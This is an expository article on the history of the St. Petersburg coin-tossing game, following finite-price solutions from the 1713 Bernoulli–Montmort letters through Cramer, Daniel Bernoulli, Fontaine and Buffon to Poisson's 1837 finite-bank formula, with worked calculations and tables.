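# Poisson's Finite-Bank Analysis of the St. Petersburg Game

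## The game and its infinite fair stake, 1713–1738

In 1837 the French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson worked out a finite price for the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game whose price is infinite under the ordinary rule of probability. He argued in § 25 of *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* that a banker cannot pay out more than he owns. He found that a player should pay less than 28 francs to enter a game against a banker with 100 million francs.

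By then the game was more than a century old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, it is named after the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Petersburg, where the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a paper on it in 1738. Daniel had learned of the problem from his cousin Nicolas, who first posed it in 1713 with a die instead of a coin.

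### The rules and the sum

In Poisson's game, a player A pays a banker B a stake in advance. They then toss a fair coin until it lands heads. B pays A 2 francs if this happens on the first toss, 4 francs on the second, 8 on the third, and in general 2^n francs on toss n. Since the game could go on forever, Poisson sets a limit of m tosses. If heads has not come up by then, the game is a draw and B pays nothing.

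Poisson's rule for what A should pay starts from the division of a prize. Suppose a hundred people each hold one of a hundred equally possible cases, and the prize goes to whoever holds the case that comes up. If they decide to split the money before the draw, each takes a hundredth, because their claims are equal. Someone who held thirty of the cases would take thirty hundredths. A chance at a prize is therefore worth the prize multiplied by the probability of winning it, and this product is the *mathematical expectation*. Where several gains are possible, the expectation is the sum of these products. Poisson took this literally and held that a person with one chance in three of receiving 60,000 francs may list 20,000 francs among his possessions. The *fair stake* is the advance payment that equals the player's mathematical expectation, so that neither side has the advantage.

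Heads first appears on toss n with probability 1/2^n, because the coin must land tails n − 1 times and then heads. The prize on that toss is 2^n francs, so the probability times the prize is 1 franc for every n.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize in francs | Adds to the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 franc |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 franc |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 franc |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 franc |
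| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 franc |

A game of at most m tosses therefore has a fair stake of m francs, so A owes a thousand francs for a game limited to a thousand tosses. Without a limit, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows beyond every finite amount, so by the rule any finite stake A offers is too small.

Poisson remarked that nobody would risk even a thousand francs on the game. Half of all games end on the first toss and pay 2 francs. To get back a stake of 1,000 francs, the player needs a prize of at least 1,024, which requires the first nine tosses to be tails. The chance of that is 1 in 512.

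### From a die to a coin

Nicolas Bernoulli (1687–1759) was a mathematician from Basel with a doctorate in law. On 9 September 1713 he sent five problems to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a Frenchman who had written a treatise on games of chance. Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) contains English translations of the letters that followed. In the fourth problem, a banker promises a player one coin if an ordinary die shows a six on the first throw, two coins if the first six comes on the second throw, three if it comes on the third, and so on. The fifth problem keeps the die but changes the prizes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 coins and so on, or to powers of three, squares, or cubes. Nicolas promised that Montmort would find "something most curious" there.

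Montmort answered in November that the last two problems were only a matter of summing series. He had evidently not summed them, and in February 1714 Nicolas showed him what he had missed. Suppose the player's expectation in the fourth problem is x. With probability 1/6 he throws a six at once and gets one coin. With probability 5/6 he misses and faces the same game with every prize one coin larger, which is worth x + 1. So x = (1 + 5(x + 1))/6, which gives x = 6 coins. If the prizes double instead, the game after a miss has every prize twice as large and is worth 2x, so x = (1 + 10x)/6. This gives x = −1/4, a negative expectation even though the player can only receive money.

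Nicolas took this fraction as a sign that the expectation was infinite or even "more than infinity". He was right at least that it is infinite, since each term of the series is 5/3 of the one before. The equation gives a wrong answer because it assumes that x is finite. In Poisson's coin game the same reasoning gives x = 1 + x, which no finite number satisfies.

Montmort could not believe that the player's advantage was infinite, but was unwilling to give up the rule that made it so. In 1715 he told Nicolas that he had enough notes for sixteen pages but not the strength to write them up, and at the end of 1716 he asked for more time because he was "absent-minded and lazy". He died in 1719, and the correspondence contains no solution from him.

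Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, introduced the coin in a letter to Nicolas from London on 21 May 1728, in which he said he believed he had the answer. To simplify the problem, he replaced the die with a coin and had the banker pay 1 coin for heads on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and 8 on the fourth. The French mathematician Alexis Fontaine used the same scale, in écus, in *Solution d'un problème sur les jeux de hasard* (1764). These prizes are half of Poisson's, so each toss adds half a coin to the expectation instead of a whole one. Comparing the figures with Poisson's requires doubling the prizes, the stake, and any ceiling or fortune the calculation assumes.

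### What the money is worth to the player

Cramer argued that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while "men of good sense" value it by the use they can make of it. The expectation is infinite only because of the enormous prizes paid when heads comes very late, on the hundredth or thousandth toss. Cramer thought a sensible man would get no more pleasure from such a prize than from ten or twenty million coins. He therefore supposed that any amount above 2^24 coins, or 16,777,216, was worth no more to him than 2^24.

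The sum then has two parts. Over the first 24 tosses, the prize rises from 1 coin to 2^23 coins, and each toss adds 1/2 coin to the game's value, for a total of 12. From the 25th toss onward, the prize stays at 2^24 coins while the probability keeps halving, so the remaining terms are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which add up to 1. The game is therefore worth 13 coins, or 26 francs with Poisson's prizes and the ceiling raised to 2^25.

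When Daniel Bernoulli printed Cramer's letter ten years later, he objected that the figure should be 12, because a player who reaches the 25th toss is already sure of a sum as good as the maximum. But Cramer's arithmetic is right. The chance of 24 tails in a row is 1/2^24, and a player who gets that far wins something worth 2^24 to him, so this case adds one coin to the expected value, which is the coin Daniel wanted to remove.

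Cramer also restated his assumption by supposing that he could never *receive* more than 2^24 coins. This limit could equally describe a banker who has no more money to pay out or a player who has no use for more, and the sum is the same in both cases. Cramer, however, based it only on how the player values money.

He did not think the ceiling quite accurate, since a hundred million pleases a man more than ten million, though not ten times as much. As an alternative, he let pleasure grow with the square root of the money, so that four times the sum gives twice the pleasure. The expected pleasure is then ½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + …, or about 1.71. The stake should be the amount whose loss would hurt that much, which is 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 coins. He thought this was closer than 13 to what people would pay.

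Nicolas was not satisfied. He replied on 3 July 1728 that ordinary people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost certain to lose most of the 20, not because they have reflected on the pleasures of the twentieth million. He had given Montmort the same explanation in 1714, that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however large the prize. Even then, he suspected that this principle lowered the proper price of a ticket in a big lottery with one or two great prizes.

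He tried to quantify the idea. If a sensible man will not pay 20 coins to play, he must regard winning 20 or more as impossible. The first prize above 20 is 32 coins, and the probability of winning 32 or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so he treats a probability of 1/32 as zero. The 16-coin prize also has a probability of 1/32, so he must ignore it too. Each of the four remaining prizes adds half a coin, which makes the game worth 2 coins. In 1732 Nicolas included the 16-coin prize and got 2½.

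Nicolas himself saw the obvious weakness in this. He started from the refusal to pay 20 coins, which he was meant to explain, and he had no independent way to decide where a probability becomes negligible. He could not say, for example, why 1/100 should count for nothing if 1/99 counts for something. Cramer pressed this objection in September. He wrote that he could at least consult himself about how much wealth he could use, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero. He added that he had been looking for a reason that would persuade himself, not trying to guess why other people refuse the game.

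Daniel Bernoulli joined the discussion later in 1728. After an exchange with Nicolas about the opponent's wealth, he sent him a draft of his own theory in July 1731. It appeared in 1738 and was translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Daniel imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that will bring him either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. By the ordinary rule, the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats. Yet the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man to buy it at that price. Daniel concluded that one has to measure a gain by its *utility*, its worth to the person who gets it. He proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already has, so a ducat adds half as much utility when a man has 2,000 ducats as when he has 1,000.

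This assumption implies that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of a fortune then adds the same amount of utility, so the late prizes in the game add little utility as they double, while their probabilities keep halving, and the expected utility is finite. On Cramer's scale of prizes, Daniel found the game worth exactly 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, about 4 to someone with 100 and about 6 to someone with 1,000. Only someone with an enormous fortune could sensibly pay 20. Writers in French adopted Cramer's phrase, *moral expectation*, for a gain valued in this way. For a very small gain, Poisson defines it as Daniel would have, as the ratio of the gain to the person's present fortune.

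### What one player owes the other

Nicolas read the draft and replied on 5 April 1732. He found the theory "most ingenious" but said it did not "solve the knot of the problem". He wanted to know how much one player owes the other, in justice or equity, for the advantage the other gives him, not how much use or pleasure a person gets from winning.

A simple bet shows how much the cousins disagreed. Two men with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even chance. For Nicolas, this is a model of a fair game because the stakes and the conditions are equal. Daniel's paper treats it as a loss for both men. Once the stakes are down, each holds 50 ducats and an even chance of 100 more, which Daniel's rule values at √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, 13 less than he had before the bet.

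Nicolas had professional reasons for putting the question as he did. Kennefick (2025), in *Roman Law on the Just Price in Nicolaus Bernoulli's Mathematics*, describes the thesis that earned him a law doctorate in 1709. Jurists of the time read Roman law as requiring a just price, meaning that each party to a contract gets as much as he gives, but they exempted contracts of chance, such as the sale of a life annuity or of a year's catch from a river. Nicolas argued that the exemption should go, because the new mathematics could put a value on a chance. He took up the chair of law at Basel in 1731, the year before his protest. Kennefick also notes that on the dominant view the just price was the market price and did not vary with the social standing of the parties. Daniel, by contrast, deliberately made the price depend on the buyer's fortune.

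The mathematical rule had grown out of the same concern. Teira, in *A note on the normative dimension of the St. Petersburg paradox*, traces it to Blaise Pascal and Christiaan Huygens, who in the 1650s asked how players should divide the stakes of an interrupted game, or what one of them could fairly charge for his place. If the rule was supposed to give just prices but gave an infinite one here, a jurist had a problem that explaining the buyer's feelings would not solve.

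Daniel reported the objection in 1738. He wrote that his cousin Nicolas accepted the theory for a man weighing his own prospects, but thought the case different for a third person who has to value them as a judge would. Daniel replied that the matter called for deliberation, not judgement. Teira argues that Daniel was replacing a legal standard with a standard of prudence, whereas the historian Lorraine Daston sees a move from law to economics. On either reading, Daniel answered a different question from the one Nicolas had asked.

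Nicolas had no full answer of his own, but he hoped that some combination of Daniel's idea, Cramer's and his own neglect of small probabilities would yield the exact stake. The same letter contains a small calculation that suggests another approach. Daniel had mentioned some relatives who lost heavily when a merchant named Muller went bankrupt, and Nicolas replied that 1,000 coins placed with a dealer who has one chance in ten of failing are worth 900 coins. This calculation uses the ordinary rule of expectation to account for the debtor's ability to pay, without involving the lender's feelings about money. In this letter, Nicolas did not apply the same reasoning to the banker in the coin game. Poisson later did, and although § 25 does not mention Nicolas, Poisson's argument that A owes B nothing for prizes B could never pay can be read as an answer to the question of 1732.

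## The banker's limited fortune before Poisson, 1730–1812

The idea of basing the game's price on the banker's fortune predates Poisson. Daniel Bernoulli seems to have suggested it by the end of 1729, before he sent his cousin anything about utility, and Alexis Fontaine published a complete formula in 1764.

### The exchange of 1730–31

Daniel first responded to the doubling problem in November 1728, attributing the paradox to the small probability of a game lasting more than 20 or 30 throws. Nicolas replied that this did not resolve the difficulty. He wanted to know whether it was right to pay an infinite sum, and he believed it was not.

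The next letter in the Bernoulli and Montmort correspondence, which Daniel wrote to his father, Johann Bernoulli, in late autumn 1729, is lost. Johann passed on some of Daniel's remarks to Nicolas, who told Daniel on 4 February 1730 that he did not think one could solve the last two problems by "valuing the riches" of the opponent. Daniel had evidently proposed something of the kind, probably in the lost letter, but it is unknown whether he had worked out a price from it.

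Nicolas countered by asking how much a banker who had already committed to play once would have to pay the player to be released from the game before any toss. He gave no argument, but he seems to have thought that the promise has a price that doesn't depend on the banker's fortune.

Daniel's idea can answer this. If the banker owns 1,000 coins, the player can never collect more than 1,000, however late heads comes. On Cramer's scale of prizes, the first ten tosses add half a coin each, and the one chance in 1,024 of a longer game adds a little under one coin. The banker should therefore be able to buy his release for just under 6 coins. Legally, he still owes the full prize even when he cannot pay it, but by releasing him the player gives up only the money he could have expected to receive. Nicolas himself reasoned this way in 1732 about money owed by an unreliable dealer.

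Daniel took almost a year to reply. In January 1731 he wrote that he no longer had the book containing the problems, and that the last two were too vague to discuss without knowing how much the other side could pay. He still considered this method "very just".

The method also leaves the answer almost unchanged where the ordinary rule already works. If the banker has only 100 coins, the expectation of 6 coins in Nicolas's fourth problem falls by less than a millionth of a coin.

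In his draft on utility six months later, Daniel considered the player's fortune instead. In the surviving letters, neither cousin calculates a stake from the banker's fortune.

### Fontaine's formula

Fontaine (1704–1771) did the calculation in a short memoir. Some accounts date it to 1754, but the biographical page *Alexis Fontaine* gives 1764 as the year of publication and lists the date of composition as unknown. The memoir appeared in a collection of previously unpublished papers that he had given to the Paris Academy of Sciences.

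Fontaine has the banker put his whole fortune of x écus on the table and the player add a stake of y écus. No prize can exceed x + y, since the banker can use the stake as well as his fortune to pay the player. Fontaine held that the condition does not change the original problem, because one can always suppose that the banker is playing with his whole fortune.

The memoir states the formula without proof. Pulskamp (2009), in *Notes to accompany the paper of Fontaine*, supplies the steps. Let 2^n be the largest prize that the money on the table can cover in full, so that

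2^n ≤ x + y < 2^(n+1).

In this formula n counts doublings, and the prize of 2^n falls due on toss n + 1. Each of the first n + 1 tosses adds half an écu to the player's expectation, as before. If all of them are tails, which has probability 1/2^(n+1), the player will take the whole x + y, no matter how much longer the game lasts. The sum has the same form as the one Cramer derived from his ceiling on pleasure. For a fair game, the stake must equal the expectation:

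y = (n + 1)/2 + (x + y)/2^(n+1).

Multiplying by 2^(n+1) and collecting the terms in y gives Fontaine's result:

y = [(n + 1)2^n + x] / (2^(n+1) − 1).

This looks circular, because one needs n to find y, and n depends on x + y. But putting the formula for y back into the two inequalities leaves a condition on the banker's fortune alone:

(2^(n+1) − n − 2)/2 ≤ x < (2^(n+2) − n − 3)/2.

The upper limit for one value of n is the lower limit for the next, so exactly one n fits any given fortune.

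Fontaine's example is a banker with a million livres. At three livres to the écu, this is 333,333⅓ écus, which lies between 262,134 and 524,277.5, the limits for n = 18. The formula then gives

y = (19 × 262,144 + 333,333⅓)/524,287 ≈ 10.1358 écus,

or about 30.41 livres. The first 19 tosses contribute 9.5 écus of this. The rest, about 0.636 of an écu, comes from one chance in 524,288 of winning everything on the table.

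One can also calculate the fortune x the banker needs from the stake y. When y is a whole number of écus, x = 4^(y−1) − y. Fontaine worked out the fortunes for stakes of 10 and 11, and the other rows below follow from the same formula.

| Fair stake in écus | Banker's fortune in écus |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 251 |
| 10 | 262,134 |
| 11 | 1,048,565 |
| 20 | 274,877,906,924 |

For the fair stake to rise by one écu, the banker must be about four times as rich. Cramer and Nicolas thought no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play, and that stake is fair only if the banker has about 275 billion coins.

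Fontaine wrote that when y is a whole number, n can be either 2y − 3 or 2y − 2, but Pulskamp points out that only 2y − 2 satisfies the inequalities. With a stake of 5 écus against 251, for example, the total is 256 écus, so n is 8 and the prize on the ninth toss is exactly that amount. The error does not affect the fortunes in the table, because the result is the same whether the 256 écus are counted as a prize paid in full or as a larger prize reduced to the amount available.

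Fontaine wrote as though people might really play the game. He described a die with three black and three white faces, and a heavy coin, black on one side and white on the other, which the players turn over before each new throw. The game ends when the colours match. He also advised the banker to keep the same sum on the table, such as 262,134 écus, so that the stake would always be 10 and never need recalculating.

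### D'Alembert's thousand écus

In *Doubts and Questions on the Calculus of Probabilities*, in the fifth volume of his *Mélanges* (dated 1767), the mathematician Jean d'Alembert called this kind of solution "illusory". He wrote that no sane player would stake 1,000 écus, however rich the banker was, even though the player would get them back if the game lasted until the eleventh toss. A footnote in the essay on earlier solutions refers to Fontaine's collection.

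Under Fontaine's rule, the fair stake can be small even when the banker's fortune is very large. A stake of 1,000 écus is fair only if the banker has 4^999 − 1,000 écus, or about 2^1998, a number with 602 digits. D'Alembert seems to have assumed that a very large fortune must produce a very large stake.

His objection survives for an imaginary banker who owns that much. Under the rule, a player would then have to pay 1,000 écus with only one chance in 1,024 of getting his money back, and it is hard to believe that anyone should. Even against Fontaine's millionaire, a player who stakes a little over 10 écus will lose money unless the first four tosses are tails, so he loses fifteen times out of sixteen. Fontaine calculated a price that favours neither side, but knowing the banker's fortune cannot tell us whether a sensible person would want to play at that price.

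D'Alembert gave a better example for this purpose in the same essay, a lottery of 2,000 tickets with a single prize of 20 million francs. By the ordinary rule, a ticket is worth 10,000 francs, and he was sure that nobody would dare to buy one. Doubt about the lottery's solvency cannot be the reason, because selling all the tickets at that price raises exactly enough to pay the prize. A defender of the rule has to say that the ticket is fairly priced but that most people would be unwise to buy it, which is close to what Daniel Bernoulli had said about his poor man.

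A year later, d'Alembert, in *On the Calculus of Probabilities*, objected to considering fortunes at all. Suppose a banker will pay one écu if the player wins a single toss. Everyone agrees that the stake should be half an écu. The player risks far more if this half-écu is all he has, but nobody adjusts the stake for that. D'Alembert concluded that the mathematical solution of the longer game must not depend on the banker's fortune either.

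But his example concerns what the player can afford to lose, while Fontaine's solution concerns what the banker can pay. People ignore the banker's fortune in the one-toss game only because they assume he has the écu. If he had just a quarter of an écu, the player could win no more than that plus his own stake, and the fair stake would drop to a quarter of an écu.

D'Alembert's own remedy was to deny that very long runs of the same result are physically possible. He suggested probabilities that more than halve at each toss, so that each toss adds less to the expectation than the one before. In one version, each toss adds 19/20 as much as the previous one, which brings the stake to 10 écus. He chose this factor by assuming that a player would pay at most 10 écus. Fontaine's formula also gives 10 écus if the banker has a suitable fortune, but one can find that fortune without first assuming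 the stake.

### All the money in France

The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon heard of the game from Cramer in Geneva in 1730 and published his views on it in an essay in 1777. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates the essay into English. In a note, Buffon credited Fontaine with bringing the banker's wealth into the problem. Buffon himself asked how much money there was for anyone to win.

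If the game ends on the thirtieth toss, the banker owes 2^29, or 536,870,912, écus. Buffon thought this was perhaps all the money in the kingdom of France. By the fortieth toss, the prize would be 1,024 times as large, more than all the money on earth. He therefore kept only the first forty terms of the series, which came to 20 écus at half an écu each. He then dropped the last ten, leaving 15 écus, because no player could expect to face a banker richer than the richest kingdom in Europe.

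Buffon's method differs slightly from Fontaine's. He counted a prize as nothing if the banker could not pay it in full, whereas Fontaine's player would still take everything the banker had. If the banker owned all 536,870,912 écus, Fontaine's formula would give 15½. Buffon's figure for France's money was a guess, but an error by a factor of four would have changed the price by only about one écu.

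Buffon did not think anyone should pay 15 écus, however. He also held that large sums bring less than proportional benefit and that one should ignore very small probabilities, and he settled on a price of 5 écus. In support, he had a child toss a coin for 2,048 games. The games paid 10,057 écus in all, about 4.9 per game. The largest prize, 256 écus, came up six times. Pulskamp's version of the formula gives 5 écus as the fair stake against a banker with only 251 écus, so Buffon's final price has little to do with the wealth of France.

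The Marquis de Condorcet looked at the game from the banker's side in *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, published posthumously in 1805. In his example, the game lasts at most 36 tosses and the player stakes 18 deniers. If heads first comes on the last toss, the banker must pay 2^35 deniers, or about 143 million livres at 240 deniers to the livre. Condorcet argued that no reasonable man with such a fortune would risk it to gain 18 deniers.

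He did not use the banker's fortune to calculate a different stake. He thought the ordinary rule gave the right average, but that players and bankers had reason to rely on it only if they could repeat the game often enough for gains and losses to balance. A single game with a tiny chance of ruin does not ensure that balance.

Fontaine's answer had not settled the matter for everyone. In 1801, Josef Nikolaus Windish-Grätz still presented the game as an unsolved problem in *Refutation of the Errors of d'Alembert*. He rejected d'Alembert's division between mathematical and physical possibility, and argued that if a mathematical principle seems to fail in nature, someone has stated or applied it badly. Fontaine could have said the same of the infinite stake, which comes from applying the rule to prizes that no banker can pay.

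Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose *Théorie analytique des probabilités* first appeared in 1812, favoured moral expectation. According to Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), he based his theory of insurance on it. Neugebauer lists Buffon and Poisson among the writers who appealed to the banker's finite wealth, but not Laplace. The list also omits Fontaine, so Laplace's absence is only weak evidence that he did not use the argument.

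There is no known evidence that Poisson had read Fontaine's memoir, although Poisson's formula gives almost exactly the same figures. He could have found the idea in d'Alembert's essay or in Buffon's, where the note on Fontaine gives the book's place and year of publication.

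## Poisson's calculation of 1837

Poisson wrote his *Recherches* to work out how often juries and courts reach the wrong verdict, but he left that question to the fifth chapter. The first four cover the general theory of probability. In Chapter 1, § 21 gives the rule for fair stakes, and § 25 takes up a difficulty with that rule that he says had once occupied people a great deal.

Earlier in the chapter, Poisson had applied the rule to practical problems. In § 22 he showed that the French state lottery had paid 5,500 times the stake for guessing three numbers, when a fair prize would have been 11,748 times. In § 23 he noted that calculations of life annuities, life insurance and pensions rest on the same rule. An infinite price for a coin game cast doubt on the rule behind these calculations, so he had good reason to look for the mistake in the terms of the game.

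### What the banker can pay

The terms leave out whether B can pay every sum A might win. Poisson argued that B's fortune has a limit, however rich he is. If B owns b francs, A can never receive more than b francs, which greatly lowers A's expectation.

Poisson keeps the rule for calculating expectation and corrects only the gains that go into it. If heads first comes on toss 50, B owes A 2^50 francs, more than a million billion. But if B owns only 1,000 francs, A gains 1,000 francs.

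To do the sum, Poisson writes b = 2^β(1 + h), where β is a whole number and 0 ≤ h < 1. This makes 2^β the largest prize that B can pay in full. If B has 100 francs, for example, he can pay the 64-franc prize but not the 128-franc one. Since 100 = 2^6 × 1.5625, β is 6 and h is 0.5625.

If the rules allow at most m tosses and m is no greater than β, B can afford even the last prize. Each toss then adds 1 franc to A's expectation, so the fair stake is m francs, just as if B had unlimited money.

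If m is greater than β, the first β tosses still add 1 franc each. On toss β + 1 the terms promise 2^(β+1) francs, which is more than b because 1 + h is less than 2. From there on A gets b, whichever toss brings heads. Together these later tosses add

b/2^(β+1) + b/2^(β+2) + … + b/2^m.

Replacing b with 2^β(1 + h) turns this into

(1 + h)(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(m−β)).

The fractions in the second bracket fall short of 1 by exactly the last of them, so they add up to 1 − 1/2^(m−β). With the β francs from the early tosses, the fair stake, which Poisson calls ε, is

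ε = β + (1 + h)(1 − 1/2^(m−β)).

When m is large, the last fraction almost vanishes, leaving

ε = β + 1 + h.

The 1 + h is B's whole fortune multiplied by the chance that the first β tosses are all tails.

The stake still grows with m, although Poisson says that it no longer does. However, all the tosses after the first β together add less than 2 francs to it, so the stake stays finite even without the limit of m tosses.

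### A banker with 100 million francs

Poisson's example is a banker with 100 million francs. The largest power of 2 within this fortune is 2^26, or 67,108,864, so β is 26. Dividing the fortune by this power gives 1.490, so h is about 0.490 and the fair stake is about 27.49 francs. Poisson himself stops at β = 26 and concludes that A would be at a disadvantage if he staked 28 francs or more, even against someone with such a "colossal" fortune.

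The first 26 tosses account for 26 francs of the stake. The other 1.49 francs come from the player's one chance in 67,108,864 of winning everything the banker has. The table shows where the banker's limit begins to matter.

| Most tosses allowed | Fair stake if B can pay any prize | Fair stake if B owns 100 million francs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 27 | 27 | 26.75 |
| 30 | 30 | 27.40 |
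| 40 | 40 | 27.49 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 27.49 |

In *Buffon's Experiment*, a passage from the second chapter of the same book, Poisson gives the results of 2,048 games that Buffon had a child play. Heads came on the first toss in 1,061 games, and no game lasted more than nine tosses. Only 124 games lasted five tosses or more, which on Poisson's scale won at least 32 francs and so covered a stake of 27.49 francs.

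At Poisson's prizes, Buffon's 2,048 games would have paid 20,114 francs, or 9.82 francs each, so someone who staked 27.49 francs every time would have lost about 36,200 francs. Poisson did not work this out, since he used the counts only to estimate the coin's chance of heads. The loss does not contradict his formula. Games of up to nine tosses account for 9 francs of the fair stake, which is close to what Buffon's games paid, and longer games account for the other 18.49 francs. A fair coin would produce about four longer games in 2,048, but Buffon's child happened to get none. Even four would probably not have made up the loss, because most of the 18.49 francs comes from much rarer games.

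### How the stake grows with the fortune

If B's fortune doubles, β goes up by 1 and h stays the same. With no limit on the number of tosses, the fair stake therefore rises by exactly 1 franc.

| B's fortune in francs | Fair stake in francs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.56 |
| 1,000 | 10.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.91 |
| 100,000,000 | 27.49 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30.86 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 40.82 |

A stake of s whole francs is fair when B owns 2^(s−1) francs. For a stake of 28 francs to be fair, B must own 134,217,728 francs. For a stake of 1,000 francs, the sum that Poisson said nobody would risk, B must own 2^999 francs, a number with 301 digits. Poisson could therefore say that no fortune is ever large enough to make β a considerable number.

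A needs only a rough idea of B's wealth. In § 21 Poisson says that a bet is equitable if both sides base their probabilities on the same knowledge. A banker usually knows his own fortune better than the player does, but this makes the game only slightly unfair. If A believes that B has 100 million francs when he has 50 million, A overpays by just 1 franc.

### When the money runs out

Poisson assumes that B hands over everything he owns when he cannot pay the full prize. He does not consider other arrangements, but they are easy to work out for the banker with 100 million francs.

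If B pays nothing unless he can pay in full, as Buffon assumed, the later tosses add nothing and the fair stake is 26 francs. If B instead pays the largest prize he can cover, 2^26 francs, they add 1 franc and the stake is 27. The last sentence of § 25 fits the first arrangement better than it fits Poisson's own formula. Poisson writes there that the possibility of B paying "intégralement", in full, should limit the stake, but his formula also counts part payments to A.

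B might also be able to pledge his future income. In § 23, Poisson discounts a sum payable in n years by dividing it by (1 + θ)^n, where θ is the annual interest rate. At 5 per cent, a perpetual income of 5 million francs a year is worth 100 million today. If B could raise that much on his income, his means would double and the fair stake would be 28.49 francs.

Then there is A's own stake, which B receives before the first toss and could use to pay the prize. Fontaine counted this money and Poisson did not. Including it changes the equation for a game without a toss limit to

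ε = β + (b + ε)/2^β,

with β now taken from the whole fund b + ε. For the banker with 100 million francs, the stake rises by less than a millionth of a franc. For one with 100 francs, the equation becomes 63ε = 484, so the stake rises from 7.56 to about 7.68 francs. Poisson could safely ignore the difference for any banker rich enough to be worth playing against.

The formula also reproduces the earlier results, though Poisson mentions neither Cramer nor Fontaine in § 25. Doubling Cramer's ceiling to 2^25, to match Poisson's prizes, gives β = 25, h = 0 and a stake of 26. Half of this stake is exactly Cramer's value of 13.

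Fontaine's banker has 333,333⅓ écus. Doubling this gives 666,666⅔, so β is 19, 1 + h is about 1.2716, and the stake is about 20.2716. Half the stake is 10.1358 écus, which matches Fontaine's figure to four decimal places. The two figures would agree exactly if Poisson had added the stake to the bank.

### A coin that is not quite fair

Poisson's calculation assumes that the coin is fair. In the next section, § 26, Poisson says that we should always expect a real coin to favour one side, though we don't know which. He does not return to the St. Petersburg game, where even a slight bias matters because its effect builds up with every toss.

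Buffon's games took 4,040 tosses, of which 2,048 were heads. Poisson estimated from this that the chance of heads was 0.50693. With such a coin, each toss adds about 1.4 per cent less to the expectation than the one before, and the fair stake against a banker with 100 million francs drops to 23.30 francs. Even against a banker with unlimited money, the fair stake would be only about 73 francs. If the coin favoured tails by the same amount, the fair stake against the banker with 100 million francs would be 32.75 francs.

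A player who thinks the two biases equally likely should average the two stakes, which gives 28.02 francs. So a stake of 28 francs, which Poisson considered too high, would be almost exactly fair. Buffon's results do not prove such a bias, since a fair coin could easily produce 28 extra heads in 4,040 tosses. As an illustration, § 26 also uses a much larger bias, with a chance of 0.55 for one side and 0.45 for the other. If A does not know which side has the advantage, that bias raises the fair stake to about 63 francs. A real coin is unlikely to be so uneven, but the result shows that the figure of 27.49 depends on the coin being almost perfectly fair, as well as on the size of the bank.

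### The player's fortune or the banker's

Poisson ends § 25 by comparing his answer with the one from moral expectation, citing Laplace in a footnote for the latter. He did not often disagree with Laplace. Bru (2005), in *Poisson, the Probability Calculus, and Public Education*, describes Poisson's style in probability as inherited from Laplace, whose memoirs of 1810 and 1811 Poisson had summarised for a journal.

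In *On Moral Expectation*, the chapter that Poisson cites, Laplace considers the same game with the same prizes of 2, 4, 8 francs and so on. Laplace argues that the prize for heads on the fiftieth toss, 2^50 francs, would not benefit the player in proportion to its size, whereas Poisson objects that nobody could pay it.

Laplace assumes that the banker always pays. Like Daniel Bernoulli, he measures the player's "moral fortune" by the logarithm of his money and looks for the stake that leaves it unchanged. If the player owns a francs and stakes x, this means that

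½ log(a − x + 2) + ¼ log(a − x + 4) + ⅛ log(a − x + 8) + … = log a.

It is easier to choose a − x, the money left after paying the stake, and then calculate a. With 100 francs left, Laplace finds that a is 107.89, so a player with 107.89 francs should stake at most 7.89. With 200 francs left, he can reuse this result, because a is then 2√(101 × 107.89), or 208.78, and the stake is 8.78. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which is less technical, Laplace writes that a player with 200 francs should stake no more than nine.

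The next table applies the same equation to two larger fortunes and sets the results beside Poisson's.

| Fortune in francs | Fair stake if the banker owns it (Poisson) | Highest prudent stake if the player owns it (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|
| 107.89 | 7.69 | 7.89 |
| 208.78 | 8.63 | 8.78 |
| 1,000 | 10.95 | 10.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.91 | 20.88 |

The columns are so close because both methods count small prizes at nearly their full value and reduce prizes that are large relative to the fortune in question. In both, doubling that fortune adds about 1 franc. If the two players are equally rich, the methods give nearly the same result.

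Laplace's equation and Poisson's formula can give very different stakes when the player and the banker have different fortunes. For a player with 200 francs and a banker with 100 million, Laplace's equation gives a stake of about 8.72 francs and Poisson's formula gives 27.49. Limiting the prizes in Laplace's equation to 100 million francs would lower the stake it gives by only a few millionths of a franc, because prizes of that size add almost nothing to the player's moral fortune.

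If instead a millionaire plays against a banker who owns 100 francs, Laplace's equation allows the millionaire to stake 20.88 francs, although his expectation is only 7.56 francs. Poisson is plainly right that the calculation must include the banker's wealth. Laplace's method can include it too, if one replaces the promised prizes with the sums the banker can pay. But it would still give a rich player and a poor one different stakes against the same banker, whereas Poisson's stake is the same for both.

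In this game, Poisson writes, "it seems to me" that B's ability to pay should limit what A gives him in advance. He offers no further argument, but his choice fits the rule he was defending. In § 21, people with equal chances of a prize have equal claims to it, regardless of their own wealth.

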